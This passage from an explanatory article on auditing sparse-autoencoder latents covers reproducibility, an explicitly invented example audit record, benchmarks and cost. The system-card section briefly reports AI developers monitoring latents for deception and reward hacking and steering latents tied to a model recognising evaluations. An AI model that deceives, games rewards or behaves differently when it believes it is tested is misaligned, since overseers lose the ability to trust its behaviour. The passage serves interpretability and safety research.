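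Bal's first attempt at byte-exact reproduction failed because the results file included the running time. After that, parallel processing changed the order of additions between runs. Even with that fixed, the Windows and Linux builds of the same software version rounded differently. Bal therefore promises byte-exact results only in one fixed environment. On other machines, Bal promises that numbers will agree to within 0.01% and threshold-sensitive counts to within 1. Bal also tests the checking code by altering a count by two or a number by 1%, either of which must trigger a failure.

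Byte-exact reproduction helps detect accidental changes to the code. Reproduction within a tolerance shows that the conclusions don't depend on one machine. Neither shows that the finding holds for new prompts or another SAE.

Steering studies are also harder to reproduce because models sample text randomly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen released all their completions, with a script that recalculates every number in the paper and stops if one doesn't match. This lets others verify the analysis without generating the text again.

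### An example record

The record below is invented, including the model, the SAE and every number. It shows the level of detail that lets a reader judge each claim separately.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and SAE | Example-2B-chat, revision 3; Example-SAE version 1.2 with 16,384 latents, trained on the base model. Explained variance 0.83 on the base model, 0.79 on the chat model |
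| Location | Residual stream after layer 12; activations divided by 20 before encoding, scaling undone before every edit |
| Latent and label | Latent 4071, "legal contracts"; one of 60 drawn at random, labelled from the selection data only |
| Refuted if | Recall below 70%, precision below 80%, ablation effect no larger than that of matched latents, or no coherent steering effect |
| Signed match | +0.71 with the difference in means between contract passages and other legal passages |
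| Firing on positives | 412 of 500 passages, one per document: 82% (95% interval 79–86%) |
| Firing on near misses | 61 of 500 passages, such as "contracting a disease": 12% (10–15%) |
| Precision on ordinary text | 168 of 200 firings were on passages about contracts: 84% (78–88%) |
| Ablation | Change in the log-probability of the next word on 300 contract passages, ablated minus baseline: −0.041 (−0.052 to −0.030). Three matched latents: −0.006 to +0.001. False discovery rate held at 10% across the 60 latents |
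| Steering doses | ±0.1, ±0.2 and ±0.4 of the median activation norm, on every token; 40 prompts, 3 completions each |
| Steering result | At +0.2, 43% of completions mention contracts (31–56%, resampling prompts) and 90% are coherent. Unsteered: 2.5%. Fifty random directions of the same norm: 1.9% |
| Failures | At +0.4, only 35% of completions are coherent. No effect on the 8 coding prompts. Negative doses uninformative, because unsteered text rarely mentions contracts |
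| Reproduction | All figures recalculated from saved completions; activations match on a second machine to within 0.01% |
| Permitted wording | "Latent 4071 fires on most passages about contracts. Removing it makes the model slightly worse at predicting them. Moderate positive steering makes the model mention contracts more often, except in answers about code." |
| Wording to avoid | "The model's concept of a contract"; any label for the negative direction; any claim about other versions of the model |

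The latent's estimated precision of 84% is above the 80% minimum set in advance, but the interval extends below 80%. The latent therefore passed on its point estimate, and reading a few hundred more firings would show whether its true precision is above 80%.

### System cards and benchmarks

AI companies now use SAE latents in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and used gradients to find latents that affect the output. These latents had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and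 used latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

These reports also cover steering. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how latents related to evaluations became more active as Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, and how Anthropic then steered along them. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has separate sections on the effects of inhibiting these representations in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer audits.

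These uses involve all three claims about a latent, since monitoring depends on detection, gradients estimate contribution, and steering tests control. Precision on ordinary transcripts is the most useful figure for a monitor of rare behaviour. Labels such as "guilt and shame" need careful wording, because a latent firing on text about guilt is not evidence that the model feels guilt.

An earlier Anthropic study is a good example of how to report steering doses. It varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured the model's general abilities throughout. Those abilities held up between −5 and 5 for every latent tested. These limits apply only to that model and its units, so other studies need to measure their own.

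Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set another good example by checking their readings of a model's internals against independent evidence. Their tool's output suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in another language. They could easily have found no such examples, so finding them supports the reading more strongly than another score computed from the same activations would. They also report that steering a poem towards a different rhyme worked only about half the time.

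SAE benchmarks evaluate whole dictionaries. *SAEBench* uses eight evaluations to compare more than 200 SAEs that vary in sparsity, dictionary size, architecture and training time. The results help researchers choose a dictionary, but an average over a dictionary can't show whether a particular latent's label is accurate. A benchmark could provide some of that evidence by adding full records for a random sample of latents from each SAE.

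### Cost and coverage

In the invented audit, ablating one latent and three controls on 300 passages takes 1,200 passes through the model. Steering one latent on 40 prompts at 6 strengths, with 3 completions for each combination, takes 720 completions. That comes to 43,200 completions for 60 latents and almost 12 million for the whole dictionary. The random directions add less computation than they seem to. They don't depend on the latent, so one set can serve every latent at the same layer, as long as the prompts and strengths are the same.

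To save effort, a researcher can steer with all the latents that passed the firing test and a random sample of those that failed, then weight the results. Testing only the latents that passed would miss those that can steer a feature without detecting it. Suppose 20 of the 60 latents pass the firing test and 18 of those can steer. Of the 40 that fail, the researcher tests 10 chosen at random, and 2 of them can steer. Each of these 10 represents four latents, so the estimate is $18 + 2 \times 4 = 26$ latents out of 60 that can steer, or 43%. Counting only those that passed the firing test would give 18 out of 60, or 30%.
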